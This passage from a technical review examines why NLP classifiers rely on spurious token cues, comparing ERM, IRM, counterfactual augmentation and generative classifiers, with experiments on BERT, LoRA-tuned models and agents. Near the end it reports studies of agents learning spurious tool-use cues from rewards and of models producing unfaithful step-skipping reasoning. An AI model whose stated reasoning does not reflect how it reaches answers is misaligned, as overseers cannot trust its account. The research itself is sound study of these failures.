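Noise in the important words reduced accuracy more on the new source, as predicted. Noise in the other words slightly improved the linear classifier on Yelp but lowered BERT's accuracy there by 13.6 points. A pretrained model may lose more from training on noisy text than it gains from the removal of the cues. The results did not follow the predicted pattern when an attention-based model or a gradient method, rather than people, selected the important words.

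The data came from people who revised texts just enough to make another label fit. A reviser who turned a negative review of a horror film into a positive one kept the word "horror", so the word appeared with both labels. In the causal model, the reviser changes the core feature. In the anticausal model, the researchers change the label and the reviser writes the text that the new label would have produced. In both models, the edit breaks the link between the label and the other feature, here the word "horror".

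With the same number of training reviews, BERT trained on a mix of original and revised reviews scored 86.6% on Yelp, against 84.3% with originals only. On Twitter posts, the scores were 82.8% and 72.6%. But the revisions have to be varied. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows in a similar model that revising only some of the core features can work worse than revising none. For example, if every reviser turned entailment into non-entailment by adding a negation, a model would learn to rely on negation alone.

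### Pretraining when the context does not settle the label

The analysis in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* has a counterpart for pretraining. Chiang's first theorem assumes that the context X₂ fully determines the label, and compares a cue X₁ with Π, the probabilities of the cue given X₂. Chiang drops this assumption in two further theorems.

Theorem 3 covers causal tasks. A hidden variable affects both the cue and the context, and only the context affects the label. Once the context is known, the cue gives no further information about the label, even if the label is partly random. The original proof requires only this property, so Π is still at least as informative as the cue.

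Theorem 4 covers anticausal tasks. The label produces the context, while a separate property produces the cue, and a hidden variable links that property to the label. Given the label, the cue and the context are independent, so

$$P(X_1\mid X_2)=\sum_y P(X_1\mid y)\,P(y\mid X_2)$$

If the distributions P(X₁|y) for the different labels are linearly independent, this equation can be solved for P(y|X₂). Π then contains everything that the context reveals about the label:

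$$I(\Pi;Y)\geq I(X_2;Y)$$

With two labels, linear independence means only that the cue is more common under one label than under the other. In the pooled two-environment example with balanced classes, the cue is positive in 85% of positive texts and 15% of negative ones. If the context is the core feature and it is positive, a perfect masked-word model gives a positive cue a probability of 71%. The label's probability follows:

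$$P(\text{positive}\mid X_2)=\frac{0.71-0.15}{0.85-0.15}=0.80$$

A stronger cue makes this calculation more reliable. Here an error of 1 percentage point in the predicted cue causes an error of about 1.4 points in the label's probability. If the cue were positive in 52% of positive texts and 48% of negative ones, the same error would cause an error of 25 points.

Theorem 4 does not ensure that Π is more informative than the cue. In the example, Π and the core feature each provide about 0.28 bits of information about the label, while the cue provides 0.39. A classifier that has both still does better on the training data if it also uses the cue. In a causal task, by contrast, the cue is connected to the label only through the context, so it cannot be more informative than the context.

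Theorem 4 also shows how a classifier could rely on the cue indirectly, through the pretrained model's prediction for another word. If, given the label, that word is independent of both the cue and the context, the prediction can contain everything that the cue and the context together reveal about the label.

### Whether a word produced by the label can be spurious

In Chiang's anticausal model, the label does not produce the cue, so the cue is easy to call spurious. The word "not" in SNLI is harder to classify. Workers asked to write a contradiction often used negation, so the label helped produce the word, and the correlation does not come only from a hidden common cause or from selection.

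If a spurious word is one that predicts the label without influencing it, then every predictive word is spurious when the label exists before the text is written. Even "excellent" would be spurious in a review with a star rating. The definition makes sense only if the label means what a reader would conclude from the text, because then the text causes the label.

It is more useful to ask whether the label would produce the same word in other environments. Crowd workers given the particular task of contradicting a caption tend to use "nobody". Someone contradicting a sentence in a newspaper may use other words, even though contradiction means the same thing. Praising a film with "excellent" is a much more widespread habit. The label causes both words, but the link between "nobody" and contradiction is more likely to weaken in other environments.

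In one of their three experimental settings, Grunenwald and colleagues insert a token that the label directly determines, but the token matches the label at different rates in the two training environments and never at test. They call the token spurious because its link to the label is unstable, even though the label causes it.

Stability is a matter of degree, and it depends on where people will use the classifier. A company that will only ever classify hypotheses written by SNLI's workers has little reason to stop using the word "nobody" as a cue. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the analyst to decide whether an association is spurious for a given use.

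### Modelling the text given the label

Schölkopf and colleagues advise researchers with an anticausal task to model P(X|Y) first and then obtain P(Y|X) by Bayes' rule. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tried this with modern networks. For text, they trained a small transformer to predict each token from the earlier ones, with a marker for the label at the start of the text. To classify a new text, the model calculates how probable the text is after each label, and the classifier chooses

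$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\Big[\log P(y)+\sum_i \log P(x_i\mid x_{<i},\,y)\Big]$$

An ordinary classifier can achieve a low loss on most examples using a few cues, and then it has little left to learn from those examples. A generative classifier has to predict every word, so it must keep learning about the rest of the text.

Li and colleagues trained all their models from scratch and tuned them without information about the groups. On CivilComments, they compared average accuracy with accuracy on the worst group:

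| Method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| Equal sampling from each class | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.8% | 61.4% |

These ordinary classifiers used a different kind of transformer from the generative classifier. When Li and colleagues trained the generative classifier's architecture to predict the label from the text, it scored 91.4% on average and 35.7% on the worst group. Training it to predict the text as well, without the label at the start, gave 91.7% and 35.4%. The benefit therefore came from modelling the text given the label, since learning to model text was not enough by itself.

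The researchers also measured how strongly individual comments changed the models during training. When the cue pointed to the right label, a comment's effect on the ordinary classifier quickly fell towards zero, but its effect on the generative classifier stayed about as large as that of the counterexamples. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof describes the same loss of learning signal in ordinary training.

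The improvement came with a drop of about 11 points in average accuracy. A classifier that just became more likely to give one label would also gain on some groups and lose on others, so these two figures alone don't show that the model relied less on cues. However, Li and colleagues report that, across training runs, generative classifiers had better worst-group accuracy than ordinary classifiers with similar average accuracy.

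A generative classifier does not solve the problem that the invariance explanation describes. In the two-environment example, a perfect model of both features given the label, combined with Bayes' rule, would give the same probabilities as the best predictor on the pooled data, so it would also follow the cue. The method can help when a network fails to learn a core feature that predicts well, but not when the cue predicts the pooled labels better than the core feature does.

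A simulation by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the core feature was a number close to the label's value. When the core feature varied so little around that value that it could classify every example, a simple generative classifier gave the cue almost no weight after 16 training examples, while an ordinary linear classifier needed thousands to do the same. When the researchers made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one, both on data like the training data and on the counterexamples.

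CivilComments was their only text dataset, and their generative model had just 42 million parameters. Classifying a text also takes a separate pass through the network for each possible label. People judged the comments after others had written them, so the task is causal by Jin and colleagues' rule. The gain therefore cannot come from matching the model to the direction in which the data arose. Reviews labeled with the writers' own star ratings would test that idea directly.

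## Tests that tell the two explanations apart

When a model relies on a cue after ordinary training, either explanation could be right. To tell them apart, researchers have to control how well the cue and the core feature predict the pooled labels, and how easy each one is to learn. The table shows what a model trained with ERM should do in four cases:

| Training data | If the learner is the cause | If the objective is the cause |
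|---|---|---|
| Core feature always right, cue easier but less reliable | Follows the cue | Follows the core feature |
| Core feature noisy, cue easy and a better predictor of the pooled labels | Follows the cue | Follows the cue |
| Core feature noisy, cue a better predictor but unstable and hard to learn | Follows the core feature unless there is a lot of data | Follows the cue |
| Cue easy and equally reliable in every environment, core feature more reliable | Follows the cue | Follows mainly the core feature, and the cue where it adds information |

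The clearest test uses a core feature that predicts the label perfectly, because a model that still follows a weaker cue must have a bias of its own. The networks of Shah and colleagues followed the weaker cue, though their inputs were lists of numbers. The closest result for text comes from the MSGS tasks, where the smaller RoBERTa models relied mostly on surface features even though grammatical features fitted the training labels equally well. That preference came from the models themselves, including whatever they had learned in pretraining.

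Many benchmark cues are easy to learn and also predict the pooled labels well. Both explanations predict that models will rely on such cues, so observing that reliance doesn't favour either one. An unstable cue that is hard to learn distinguishes the two explanations. The coloured-digit images of Marty and colleagues included a cue of this kind, and their description-length account predicts that networks adopt it only when they have enough data. On that account, whether networks adopt the cue depends on the learner's preference when the dataset is small and on the objective when it is large.

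A cue's stability across environments affects IRM but not ERM, which uses only the pooled data. If an easy cue is equally reliable in every environment, IRM has no difference to detect, and a learner with a simplicity bias could keep overusing the cue.

Most experiments on text compare IRM with ERM, which mainly tests a remedy. An improvement under IRM does not identify the cause, because IRM's penalty can also correct a model that overuses an easy, unstable cue out of simplicity bias. If IRM brings no improvement, the environments may not have differed in the relevant cue, or the simplified IRMv1 penalty may have failed in one of the ways Kamath and colleagues describe. The results for ERM alone are better evidence about the cause, if one knows how well each feature predicts the training labels.

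### Nine settings with a reversed cue

Grunenwald and colleagues compared ERM with IRMv1 on three datasets. The tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covered, and whether a film description belonged to a thriller or a romance. For each dataset, they created a cue in three ways:

- **Label-generated cue.** They added 20% noise to the training labels, then inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" before function words throughout the text. The word matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other.
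- **Confounding.** A hidden variable changed some of the training labels, and the inserted word indicated the value of that variable. The word was wrong about it 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection.** They inserted nothing, but chose texts so that an existing property went with the label 70% or 90% of the time. Helpful book reviews had high star ratings, for example, and romances had long descriptions.

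Both methods used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with about 66 million parameters. The researchers froze it and trained only a linear output layer on the 768 numbers it produced for each text. At test, they reversed the cue completely. The table also gives accuracy on ordinary validation data, where the cue still worked:

| Cue | Dataset | ERM, ordinary | IRM, ordinary | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
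|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Book reviews | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label-generated | News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label-generated | Film genres | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | Book reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounding | News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Confounding | Film genres | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
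| Selection | News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection | Film genres | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

In all nine settings, IRM did better on the reversed test, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, and worse on the ordinary data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because the cue was still useful there. The classes stayed balanced throughout, as IRM requires for the anticausal film-genre task.

The ERM results fit the invariance explanation. In the book-review task with a label-generated cue, the inserted word matched 80% of the pooled training labels. IRM's 67.2% accuracy on the reversed test suggests that a linear layer can judge helpfulness correctly in about two-thirds of reviews. If 20% of the training labels are wrong, predictions that accurate would match only about 60% of the training labels. A learner with no preference for easy features would therefore rely on the inserted word, and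 ERM's 11.7% accuracy on the reversed test suggests that ERM nearly always did.

Freezing the encoder strengthens this argument, because training a single linear layer has no poor local solutions in which the model could get stuck after learning the cue first. But how easily a feature is learned can still matter. Puli and colleagues showed that even a linear model can favour a feature with large values, and a word repeated throughout a text strongly affects DistilBERT's output, which here was averaged over all the tokens.

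Results from a frozen encoder also do not show what would happen in ordinary fine-tuning, where the model can change its features. It might learn to extract the core feature better and rely less on the cue.

#### Changing the gap between environments

In a further test, the researchers varied the gap in the cue's reliability between the two training environments while keeping the average reliability fixed. For label-generated cues and selection, the average was 85%, so a gap of 20 points meant 75% in one environment and 95% in the other. With no gap, the cue was equally reliable in both environments, and IRM behaved like ERM. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the cue, and its accuracy on the reversed test tended to rise as the gap widened.

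This is good evidence that IRM's advantage came from comparing the environments and not from a general benefit of adding a penalty. It doesn't help explain why ERM uses cues, because the cue's average reliability in the pooled data was the same at every gap. The description of the confounding test contains an error, because with an average error rate of 5%, the largest gap, 18 points, would require a negative error rate in one environment.

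#### Adding noise to the labels

A test that varied the label noise addresses the cause more directly. The researchers kept the cue's reliability fixed and made the training labels less related to the content of the text. The table shows accuracy on the reversed test for label-generated cues, averaged over cue strengths. IRM used its default penalty weight of 100.

| Dataset | Method | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 25% noise |
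|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | ERM | 80.7% | 64.5% | 41.0% | 30.9% |
| News | IRM | 73.3% | 78.2% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Book reviews | ERM | 41.2% | 24.8% | 11.2% | 6.1% |
| Book reviews | IRM | 67.6% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| Film genres | ERM | 51.6% | 35.0% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| Film genres | IRM | 68.5% | 71.6% | 73.3% | 73.8% |

The inserted words were just as easy to detect at every noise level, yet ERM relied on them much more as the noise increased, so ease of detection cannot explain the whole pattern. How well the core feature predicts the training labels also matters, as the invariance explanation requires. But the compression account of simplicity bias makes the same prediction, because noise reduces the core feature's advantage over the cue.

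Even without label noise, ERM did badly on book reviews and film genres. The core feature is still imperfect after the noise is removed, so these results don't show whether a biased learner would follow the cue when the core feature is perfect. IRM's results suggest that the frozen encoder gives a linear layer only enough information to classify roughly 70% of these texts correctly. On news topics, which are easier to recognize, ERM scored 80.7% without noise, higher than IRM.

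The paper claims that IRM always beat ERM in this search, but its own results contradict this. For news without label noise, ERM did better than three of the four versions of IRM. In the confounding results, ERM did better than every version of IRM on all three datasets and at all noise levels, with accuracies between 73.8% and 87.5%. In the main experiment, ERM scored only 24.4% to 62.2% with this kind of cue. The confounding rows may come from data on which the cue was not reversed, but the paper does not explain the difference.

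#### How the researchers chose the penalty weight

The researchers tried values of 50, 75, 100 and 125 for IRM's penalty weight, λ, and compared accuracy on the reversed data. They chose 100 because it was best or nearly best in 31 of 48 combinations of settings, although the design they describe would produce 72. They do not mention using a separate reversed dataset to make this choice. A developer who does not know how the cue will change could not choose λ this way.

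The choice among these four values probably explains little of the largest gains. On book reviews with label-generated cues, accuracy on the reversed test varied by at most 5 points across the four values, while IRM's gain over ERM was 55.5 points. This is less clear for the smallest gains. Some settings were sensitive to λ. In the news task with selection and 20% label noise, raising λ from 100 to 125 lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 61.2%. The paper does not explain why the search began at 50.

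### Gender and profession

Grunenwald and colleagues also used a correlation that already existed in the text, between gender and profession in Bias in Bios. This dataset contains about 397,000 short biographies labelled with both. Each task paired a profession held mostly by men with one held mostly by women, such as physician and nurse. The model did not receive the gender label, but it could infer gender from names and pronouns.

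The researchers selected biographies so that the person's gender was the usual one for the profession in 99% of one training environment, 80% of the other, and none of the test data. Averaged over ten pairs, accuracy was 43.35% with ERM and 78.78% with IRM. This experiment used a λ of 1,000, and the paper reports no search for that value.

IRM's gain was larger when the encoder represented the two professions similarly. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five least similar. But IRM did not always solve the problem. It raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals, which is still slightly worse than guessing. For DJs and paralegals, the gain was 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 13.2 points over three runs.

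ERM relies more on gender when the professions are similar, but this comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The effect could come from extractability, since the encoder makes similar professions harder to tell apart. But a profession that is hard to recognize also predicts the label less well, so even an unbiased learner would rely more on gender.

The order of the steps matters here too. To make gender competitive, the researchers also changed 25% of the training labels, apparently after they had selected the biographies. If so, gender carried no information about which labels had changed, and a model that recognized every profession correctly would have gained nothing by using it. ERM's reliance on gender would then come largely from imperfect recognition of the profession, as in the regressions of Kaushik and colleagues with a noisy core feature. In the experiments with label-generated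 cues, the noise came before the words, so the words also helped to predict the wrong labels.

### Actor names and the cost of ignoring a cue

Inserted words like "moon" have little to do with a book review's helpfulness, so the researchers also tested a more meaningful cue. They replaced actor mentions in 5% of the training film reviews with "Morgan Freeman" or "Adam Sandler". In one environment, Freeman always appeared in positive reviews and Sandler in negative ones. In the other, this pairing held 85% of the time.

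They tested every review in its original form, with the actor who matched its label and with the other actor:

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Matching actor | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading actor | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three combined | 73.9% | 70.4% |

IRM made the model much less sensitive to the actor but also less accurate on the original reviews. A weaker penalty of 10 raised combined accuracy slightly, to 74.5%, but most of the sensitivity remained. With this penalty, the misleading actor lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on average, compared with 18.6 for ERM and 4.9 for IRM with a penalty of 100.

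The 4.9-point average combines two opposite effects. The misleading actor's name lowered accuracy by 14.8 points in negative reviews and raised it by 5.1 points in positive ones, so the model had begun to treat Sandler as a sign of praise. If the model had ignored the name, accuracy would not have changed in either group.

Reversed tests in general have a weakness, because a model gains accuracy by using a cue backwards when the cue always points to the wrong label. The nine main settings have no comparable test with the cue removed, so some of IRM's gain there could come from backwards use. A complete reversal is also extreme. In practice, a cue may only become weaker, and a model that still uses it a little may then do better than one that ignores it.

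The best penalty also depended on how common the cue was. When 10% of training reviews had a substituted actor, IRM's combined accuracy was highest with a penalty of 10. When 25% of reviews had one, accuracy was highest with penalties of 25 and 50, and the penalty of 50 reduced the average effect of a misleading actor from 29.1 points to 11.5. A developer would therefore need to know something about the cue to choose the penalty.

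### Earlier results with fine-tuned BERT

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, found much smaller gains on natural language inference. They fine-tuned all of BERT, so their study covers a case that the frozen encoder leaves out. Their first experiments, though, used a small network and an artificial task in which one character entails another if the two are the same.

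In that task, Dranker and colleagues changed 25% of the training labels and then added a character to the hypothesis that matched the label 80% or 90% of the time. ERM scored 85.3% in training and 0% when they reversed the character's meaning and removed the label noise, while IRM scored 75.4% and 100%. They note that the label noise was necessary because it made the added character a better predictor than the relation between the two original ones. They designed the test to match the case that the invariance explanation describes, so IRM's success supports that explanation only for such cases.

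They then inserted artificial markers into SNLI, one for each of the three labels. The marker was right in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. The table compares the two methods with a reference model that they trained without markers:

| Model | Marker right 80% of the time | Marker right 33% of the time | Marker always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
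| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

BERT can classify about 90% of these examples without the marker, so the rest of the text predicts the label better than the marker does. ERM therefore lost only about 10 points when the marker was always wrong. IRM recovered less than half of that loss.

Even an unbiased learner could rely partly on the marker, as ERM did. The marker matched the label 80% of the time on average, and each of the two wrong markers appeared 10% of the time, so a given marker was eight times as likely under its own label as under either of the others. The best predictor for the pooled data would therefore follow the marker whenever the text favoured another label by odds of less than eight to one. Simplicity bias could have added to the effect, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

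#### Cues that were already in the data

Dranker and colleagues built all their environments by varying the strength of a cue. For their most realistic test, they used the two best-known cues in inference data, word overlap and word patterns in the hypothesis. Grunenwald and colleagues incorrectly describe this study as using the genres of MultiNLI as environments.

To do this with a cue they could not insert, they trained a second model on only the cue, such as the hypothesis without its premise. The cue agreed with the label in examples this model got confidently right and misled in examples it got confidently wrong. They mixed these examples so that the cue was right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and added examples where the cue gave little information.

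On examples where the hypothesis cue was misleading, accuracy was 62.6% with ERM and 65.1% with IRM. For the overlap cue, the scores were 62.7 and 64.1 with both labels weighted equally, and IRM's score had a standard deviation of 3.9 across runs. IRM did 1 to 2 points worse than ERM on examples without a clear cue. Some of the low accuracy on misleading examples is probably because they are harder, since human annotators disagreed about them more often.

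The gains did not carry over to existing challenge sets. After training on the overlap environments, IRM did worse than ERM on HANS. Its improvement had come from entailed pairs with little overlap. It had done slightly worse on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, which are the pairs designed to mislead models in HANS.

IRM tended to beat ERM when many training examples contained the cue, the cue was strong, and the dataset was large. With smaller datasets, some runs collapsed and scored near chance even on the training data. These experiments did not use reversed data to decide when to stop training, whereas the frozen-encoder study used it to choose λ.

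These conditions help reconcile the two studies. In the frozen-encoder experiments with inserted words, the cue occurred throughout the data, noisy labels weakened the core feature, and ERM relied heavily on the cue, so IRM had a lot to correct. By contrast, a fine-tuned BERT already classified most inference examples by their content. IRM's weak results therefore concern its value as a remedy and do not show that ERM can recognize unstable cues.

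### Environments that researchers did not build

Separating data by a known cue makes the cue's instability visible, but real sources of text differ in topic, style and many other ways at once. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, tested several training methods on ten datasets with more natural divisions. Two of the datasets contain ordinary text and one contains computer code:

| Task | Division of the data | Measure | ERM | IRM |
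|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | Demographic group mentioned | Accuracy on the worst group | 56.0% | 66.3% |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Completion of Python code | Software project | Accuracy on method and class names | 67.9% | 64.3% |

IRM improved only the first result. Koh and colleagues attribute that gain to their implementation showing the model more examples from the minority group, so the improvement is not evidence for the invariance penalty. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, did better still, at 70.0%, but remained far below the 92.2% that ERM reached on average over all comments.

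In these comparisons, the researchers chose the penalty weights on validation data whose shift was similar but not identical to the one at test, which is closer to a developer's situation than searching on the test distribution. The comparisons provide less evidence about spurious cues, because reviewers differ in their standards and in how clearly they write, so some may be hard to classify even without a misleading cue. In the Amazon data, accuracy for the worst-served reviewers was similar whether or not the model had trained on reviews by the same people. If no cue changes its meaning between reviewers, a method designed to detect such changes has nothing to correct.

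### Whether causal features generalize better

The invariance explanation relies on the idea from causal inference that the causes of a label predict it in the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested a practical consequence of this idea on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they selected the features that influence the outcome and compared models using only these features with models using all available features.

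The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, on data from both the original source and a new one. They also lost no more accuracy between sources than the causal models did, as Nastl and Hardt report. Training methods based on causality did no better than standard models with the causal features, and algorithms that search for causes either failed to run or selected features that did no better than those the researchers chose.

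*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the datasets did not meet the conditions under which causal features should generalize better. Several causal features changed their relation to the outcome between sources, while some non-causal features kept theirs. The paper concludes that the results show that these conditions failed and do not test whether causal predictors generalize better when the conditions hold.

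Even with this reply, much of the original point stands for practitioners, because it is hard to know in advance whether the assumptions hold. The distinction between causal and stable features matters more for explaining cue reliance. A non-causal feature, such as the word "excellent" in a review with a star rating, can be useful in a new environment if it stays linked to the label, and dropping it then only loses information.

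All 16 tasks use tabular data, in which each column has its own meaning, such as a person's age, so the results may not carry over to text. The study also compares sets of features that people chose, so it does not show why a network prefers one feature to another. The results are a reason for caution about treating causal selection as a remedy, but they do not rule out either explanation of reliance.

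### Testing a cue that is hard to learn

The cues in the experiments on fine-tuned and frozen BERT models were mostly easy to detect as well as unstable. To vary these properties separately, researchers could insert two neutral words into each text, such as "moon" or "sun" followed by "pine" or "ash". In one version, the first word alone would match the label. In the other, each word would be equally common under both labels, and only the combination would match the label, as in XOR. "Moon" with "pine" and "sun" with "ash" would go with positive texts, and the other two combinations with negative ones.

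Both versions could use the rates from the two-environment example, with the cue right 95% and 75% of the time and enough label noise to make the core feature right 80% of the time. The best predictor for the pooled data would then rely on the single word in one version as much as on the combination in the other. If fine-tuned models relied on both cues equally, the objective would be enough to explain that reliance. If they followed the single word but not the combination, the learner's preference for easy features would also matter. Repeating the test with more training data would show whether that preference lasts or only delays the use of the harder cue.

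## Token cues in current large language models

The best-known experiments on token cues used classifiers such as BERT, with at most a few hundred million parameters and ordinary fine-tuning. Developers now also adapt models with billions of parameters, often by training a small add-on, by rewarding good outputs, or only by writing a prompt. A model can learn a cue in pretraining, in fine-tuning, or from examples in the prompt. Recent experiments cover all three routes, but the largest model tested with a reported size has 27 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models remain mostly untested.

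### A date that gives away the class

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained model's weights fixed, trains pairs of small matrices, and adds their products to those weights. The rank of these matrices limits how much fine-tuning can change the model, and rank 1 allows the least change.

Mateos Salles and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on film reviews, financial texts, commonsense questions and short biographies. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into the training texts of one class only. In the simplest test, they inserted a single date at a random position in every training text of that class.

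The researchers then put a date into all 25,000 test texts. A model trained on data in which dates marked class 0 assigned 24,686 of the texts to class 0, compared with 14,003 for the base model. A model trained with dates marking class 1 assigned 24,488 texts to class 1, so the date determined the predicted class of almost every text.

This result measures robustness to a perfect cue, not simplicity bias. Whether a date was inserted gives the right label for every training text, so even a learner with no preference for easy features would use it. The data also contain no second environment in which the date relates differently to the label, so they give no evidence that the cue is spurious.

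#### Why a higher rank can help or hurt

The effect of rank depends on how much of each text the cue takes up. In a further test, half the training texts of one class carried the cue, either as a single token or as inserted tokens equal to 10% of the text's length. Mateos Salles and colleagues compared accuracy on test texts with the same kind of insertion and on unmodified ones. The table shows the difference in percentage points for a model with 335 million parameters on film reviews:

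| Cue | Amount | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name | One token | 0.67 | 2.07 | 3.00 |
| Country name | 10% of the text | 8.25 | 4.40 | 3.92 |
| HTML tag | One token | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.84 |
| HTML tag | 10% of the text | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.26 |
| Date | One token | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.62 |
| Date | 10% of the text | 11.54 | 4.58 | 3.95 |

The gap grows with the adapter's rank when each text contains one country name or tag, and shrinks with rank when each contains many. The researchers argue that a low-rank adapter's limited capacity to memorize protects it from a weak cue, and that a higher-rank adapter can fit both a dominant cue and the content of the text.

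The table fits this account. A rank-1 adapter apparently does not learn a single country name in a long review, but when such names appear throughout the review, it learns them and much less of the content. A rank-64 adapter learns both, so the number of cue tokens matters less. Single dates are an exception, perhaps because a date stands out more in a film review than a country name does.

For the film reviews, the gap in accuracy between the modified and unmodified sets cannot exceed 25 points, because the cue appears in half of one class, or a quarter of the reviews. A model that relied only on dates would reach this maximum, with 75% accuracy on the modified set and 50% on the unmodified one. But a model that correctly classified 96% of the reviews that receive the cue when the dates were absent could gain only 1 point, even if it relied on every date. The gap of less than 1 point for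 Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters could therefore occur even if the model used the cue. The maximum is lower with more classes. It is about 10 points for the five-way commonsense questions, and several of the smaller models stayed close to that at every rank.

Training time had a similar effect to rank. For a 22-million-parameter model trained with a rank-1 adapter and many inserted dates, the gap was 20.1 points after 500 steps, 7.0 after 5,000 and 5.3 after 30,000. The model relied almost entirely on the dates at first and learned to use the content later, although three-quarters of its training reviews contained no inserted date. Simplicity bias predicts this order, but the model's eventual reliance on the dates is not evidence of that bias.

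Larger models and fully fine-tuned models can still rely on spurious token cues. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12.3 points on film reviews with many dates. When the researchers trained all the weights of five smaller models instead of an adapter, the gaps ranged from 1.5 to 14.8 points, and the largest was in a 3-billion-parameter model. Cleaning the data by having language models paraphrase it may not help either, because the models removed markup but tended to keep dates and country names.

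### Rewards and reasoning steps

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) tested whether agents learn cues from rewards. The agents can call a search engine or run code while answering a question. The researchers marked factual questions in the training data with a cue that suggested searching, then tested the agents on mathematics problems, where a search is unnecessary. When the cue resembled a web index, the measure of search use rose by 19.9 on one set of problems and 39.2 on another.

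The reverse test showed little effect. After training with code-related markers on mathematics problems, the agents ran unnecessary code about as often as before on one factual test set and, with one of the markers, slightly more often on another. The imbalance in the training data was the same in both directions, so the strength of the correlation alone cannot explain the difference. But the tasks also differed, and an agent may gain more from learning when to search than when to run code. The asymmetry is therefore only weak evidence that the learner has a preference of its own.

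Many recent models write out intermediate steps before answering, but they may still rely on spurious cues instead of using more of the input. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on artificial arithmetic problems with worked steps. In some problems, one number took a special value that correlated with the solution. Throughout training, the models relied more on skipping steps when that shortcut was available. Because the tasks were small and artificial, the result shows a possible mechanism but not how often large reasoning models behave this way.

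### Checking reliance by removing the cue

A developer with a real dataset does not know in advance which cues it contains. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short test that a computer can run on any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a label in two separate parts of the training data.
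3. A screening step looks at texts that have the pattern but a different label. It keeps the pattern if the classifier predicts the associated label there more often than it does on texts without the pattern.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and another language model checks the edits. A pattern counts as exploited if the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls clearly enough.

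For MultiNLI, the pipeline selected ten patterns, including several forms of word overlap and negation. Step 4 confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but had almost no effect on RoBERTa. Another pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of its label by about ten, but neither model relied on it.

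The two classifiers had the same training data and the same kind of loss, so correlations in the data alone cannot explain why they differ. The difference fits the idea that the ease of extracting a feature from the pretrained model matters. But it does not rule out the invariance explanation, because a model that represents contradiction more accurately would rely less on the cue even without a bias towards easy features.

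On film reviews, by contrast, BERT exploited none of the cues tested. The pipeline found ten words or patterns that predicted sentiment in each of two datasets, but there were enough texts to test only five in one dataset and eight in the other. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that sentiment words express the label itself, so no reliance on a spurious cue should appear. The design also favours this result. An edit that preserves the label can replace a word of praise only with other praise, so a model could depend heavily on such words and still give the same answer.

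When several patterns occur in one text, the editor normally removes them together, so the measured drop is an upper bound on the effect of any one of them. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 6 did not keep the correct label. The method also covers only patterns that can be written as a test on the text, which excludes cues such as general writing style.

The confirmed patterns still helped make models more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to divide the training data into groups and to build a simple model of the biases. With the best method for each test, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from about 52% to 65%. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%.

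Without these corrections, RoBERTa scored much higher than BERT on HANS (74.5%) but lower on the worst CivilComments group (55.7%). More pretraining seems to have weakened the word-overlap cue but not the link between identity terms and toxicity.

### Cues that models bring with them

A model can follow a cue in a task without being fine-tuned on that task. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries documented each of 16 diseases. They ran each case twice, changing only one word that gave the patient's gender. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, with the highest rate for hypertension.

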